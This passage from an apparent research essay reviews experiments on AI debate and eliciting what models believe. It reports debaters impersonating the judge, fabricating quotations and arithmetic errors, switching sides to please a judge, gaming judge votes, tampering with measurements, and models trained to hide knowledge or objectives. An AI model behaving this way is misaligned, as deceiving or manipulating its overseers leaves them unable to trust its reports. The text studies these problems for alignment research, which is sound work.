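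These experiments probably understate how easily a debater could learn to simulate a human judge. The students may have had little experience of how smaller language models go wrong, whereas a model trained on human writing has seen many human mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this problem *imitation saliency*. Their initial tests with different kinds of error suggest that students recover more of the gap when the supervisor's mistakes are harder to imitate. They also warn that pretraining text already contains people's answers to many similar questions, so knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a prediction about a new protein, might be harder to draw out.

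### Debaters that choose a side

Burns and colleagues' student models had no opponent to answer and no judge to persuade. The experiments in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) were closer to debate. Models were given a description of a judge and often switched to the side that judge would favour.

In those experiments, the description did not match the real judge. The judge was told to stay objective and played no character, so the models could not win it over by switching sides to match its outlook. They may even have lost some debates by switching, since a model arguing alone won more often with its own view than against it, whether it had chosen the side or the researchers had assigned it. The switching therefore shows that untrained models will act on a prediction about the judge, but training with this judge might have discouraged them from switching.

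The models' insincere arguments, which another model had preferred, were also more aggressive and engaged more with the opponent. The researchers suggest an explanation from studies of people, which find that lying takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. A reader could mistake these for better arguments, though the researchers say it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems. The preference matters for training because a judge who scores each argument separately might reward insincerity even if a judge who rules on the whole debate does not.

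The rules can also reward a debater for something unrelated to its beliefs, such as speaking second. In debates where the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's statement in every round, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing.

A more basic difficulty is establishing what a model believes. Carro and colleagues used a consistency test that removed 155 of their original 300 questions, and they still describe it as relatively weak. A model that had learned from human ratings to say what the average rater likes would answer just as consistently, so the test would seem to show that it sincerely believed its answers.

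### Whether the model still holds the truth

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. They have tested this on "quirky" models, which they train to give wrong answers in certain contexts. The main study is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). According to a summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes (simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input) could recover the correct answers even when these models answered wrongly.

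A dishonest debater might therefore still contain the truth in a recoverable form. But this does not tell us whether it is a belief-first liar or a judge simulator, because a simulator can also store the belief without using it. If researchers train the probe on questions that people can answer, it may also learn to detect what a well-informed person would call true rather than what the model believes, because the two are the same on those questions.

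*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that tries to deal with chance associations by using causal probing to test whether information located inside a language model is real knowledge. The method then draws that knowledge out without changing the weights. The paper reports finding such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. In some of the remaining cases, the model may not have known the answer. For a debater, it would be more useful to know how often the hidden knowledge affected the choice of answer.

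A model's behaviour elsewhere can also reveal what it believes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. Such models are closer to the belief-first liar than to the simulator, because the hidden fact shapes what they write. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to deny their knowledge, so the experiment does not show that training on a judge's verdicts would produce the same denial.

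The same method could work on a debater. Suppose a model argues that the Concorde crashed on a test flight but, in an unrelated conversation, lists the crash among accidents that killed paying passengers. That would show it still holds the belief it argued against.

The judge in that example is wrong because of a prior belief, but evidence can also mislead a judge. In *measurement tampering*, an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to check, as when someone steals the SmartVault's diamond and leaves the camera showing it in place. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduces benchmarks for testing methods of catching this. It lists training a policy, and measuring its success more directly, as future work that current AI systems could largely support. Until someone does that work, the benchmarks can show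 whether a detector recognises tampering but not whether a trained model would learn to report it. Cases like these would suit a debate experiment because the judge could see measurements that all agree and are all wrong.

### Reports with their own reward

Trainers can ask a model for a separately rewarded report instead of probing it. Barak and colleagues, for example, trained a model to write confessions. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, they compare confessing to turning yourself in through an anonymous tip line.

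The letter-writing experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to report honestly or to predict the judge's decisions. The judge could easily check an admission, so a model that predicted the judge's decisions would also have admitted the miscounts. The two policies would produce different behavior on a fault that the model knows about but the judge could not confirm even after being told.

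In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a separate team tested whether this kind of honesty spreads to new subjects. They trained models on examples of simple mistakes followed by honest admissions, then tested whether the models would reveal hidden objectives. The training made models more likely to admit their hidden objectives, provided they could put them into words.

The researchers describe several limits to this result. The models' only incentive for secrecy was a strong instruction not to reveal the objective, so a model that confessed was also disobeying. Training might have made the models less obedient as well as more honest, and the test could not separate the two effects. The hidden objectives were also written in the prompt, and models may behave differently with objectives they acquire through training.

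The condition that a debater can put its objectives into words could be the hardest to meet. A debater that learned through thousands of small rewards to go along with a judge's misconceptions might have the habit without being able to describe it. In an honest confession, it could then mistakenly state that it had argued for what it believed.

### Debaters trained by self-play

Only a few groups have trained language models to debate. As Kenton and colleagues point out, Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters wrong answers half the time in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The paper's result therefore can't show which answers the debaters would have chosen.

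In Google DeepMind's experiment, Alice chose her own answer. The judge model got 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems right when it tried to solve them itself. Alice's accuracy peaked well above that with or without a critic, so she had not simply learned to give the answer the judge would have reached alone. She could still have reached those scores by predicting which solutions the judge would accept, because a judge can often follow a correct solution that it could not have found. Training on verified answers, with no judge, reached 77.3%, about 2.6 points above the peak with a critic.

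Without a critic, Alice learned to persuade the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and sometimes by declaring the math problem flawed. The impersonation appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always once it was 60% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial. With a critic, most of Alice's tactics were gone from her late-stage solutions, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

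Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would remove deliberate lying. They instructed Alice to give a wrong final answer, and at first she did, sometimes remarking that she was supposed to get it wrong. As training continued, she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, with or without a critic. The researchers think solving the problems was the easier way to win. The result supports the hope that debaters drop lies that lose, but it is little evidence about whether they drop lies that win. The researchers also call the test relatively mild because the dishonesty came from a prompt and not from earlier training.

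Bob's behaviour changed in the opposite direction. In some runs, he was instructed to act as an "honest broker" and confirm Alice's solution when it was right. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and ended up making the same nitpicking objections as a Bob instructed to attack. This happened because changing even one of the judge's eight votes earned him an eighth of the full reward.

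A further experiment suggests that Bob could have told correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for correctly classifying her solutions, and he became reasonably good at this on new problems. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. A debater facing such a judge would find it much easier to form an accurate belief than to learn how to win with it.

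The contrast between Alice and Bob was sharper when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. When they also instructed him to mislead the judge, he made up arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. The two players shared one set of weights, so the same network learned to give more correct answers in one role and to fabricate evidence in the other. The different rewards for the two roles explain this much better than a general preference for honest policies does.

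Kenton and colleagues repeated the training without a critic on a random fifth of the problems. They found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics learned from verified answers. They think this is because a judge's exploitable mistakes are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore have a large effect. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a short rule about the judge predicts many verdicts. But they compared persuading the judge with learning new mathematics, whereas an honest reporter only has to report what the model already believes, which may carry over to new questions just as easily.

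Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a cheaper stand-in for debate training in 2026. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions and up to 50 critiques of each, and the judge scored every pairing. They then imitated training with *best-of-n* selection, which draws *n* solutions from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. The probability of keeping the solution ranked *r* from the bottom of a pool of *N* is

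(*r* ÷ *N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) ÷ *N*)ⁿ

The judge's favourite solution in a pool of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. If the judge's favourites are often wrong, accuracy falls as *n* rises. This happened on programming problems with no critic, where selection increased the proposer's win rate but reduced its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. On visual puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

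Selecting stronger critiques as well made almost no difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind results, where fixed critics did no better than no critic and the benefit appeared only when Bob trained alongside Alice. The difference may come from the methods. Best-of-n selection works on one question at a time, so a model can't learn a trick that works on every question, a limitation the Arcadia researchers acknowledge. A model trained across many questions could learn tricks that defeat a fixed critic. A judge simulator would also have its advantage in that kind of learning, so best-of-n selection can't show whether training would favour one.

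The table shows what each of these experiments included.

| Experiment | Measure of the model's belief | Questions where the supervisor is known to be wrong | Training on the supervisor's verdicts | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Only an average, from the ceiling | Yes | Yes, on its labels | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Repeated answers | No, the questions have no agreed answer | No | Yes |
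| Arcadia Alignment | No | Yes | No, selection only | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Google DeepMind experiment lacks only a measure of belief, which its researchers could add by asking Alice each problem several times with no judge involved. Alice gets better at mathematics as she trains, so they would need to repeat the measurement during training, ideally using her internal activity as well as her answers.

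Mathematics may still be too favourable a test of honest reporting. If a judge's mistakes there are mostly calculation errors, a simulator has little to predict, and a critic can often point to the faulty line. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but false arguments to be much harder for a judge to recognise on subjects without checkable answers.
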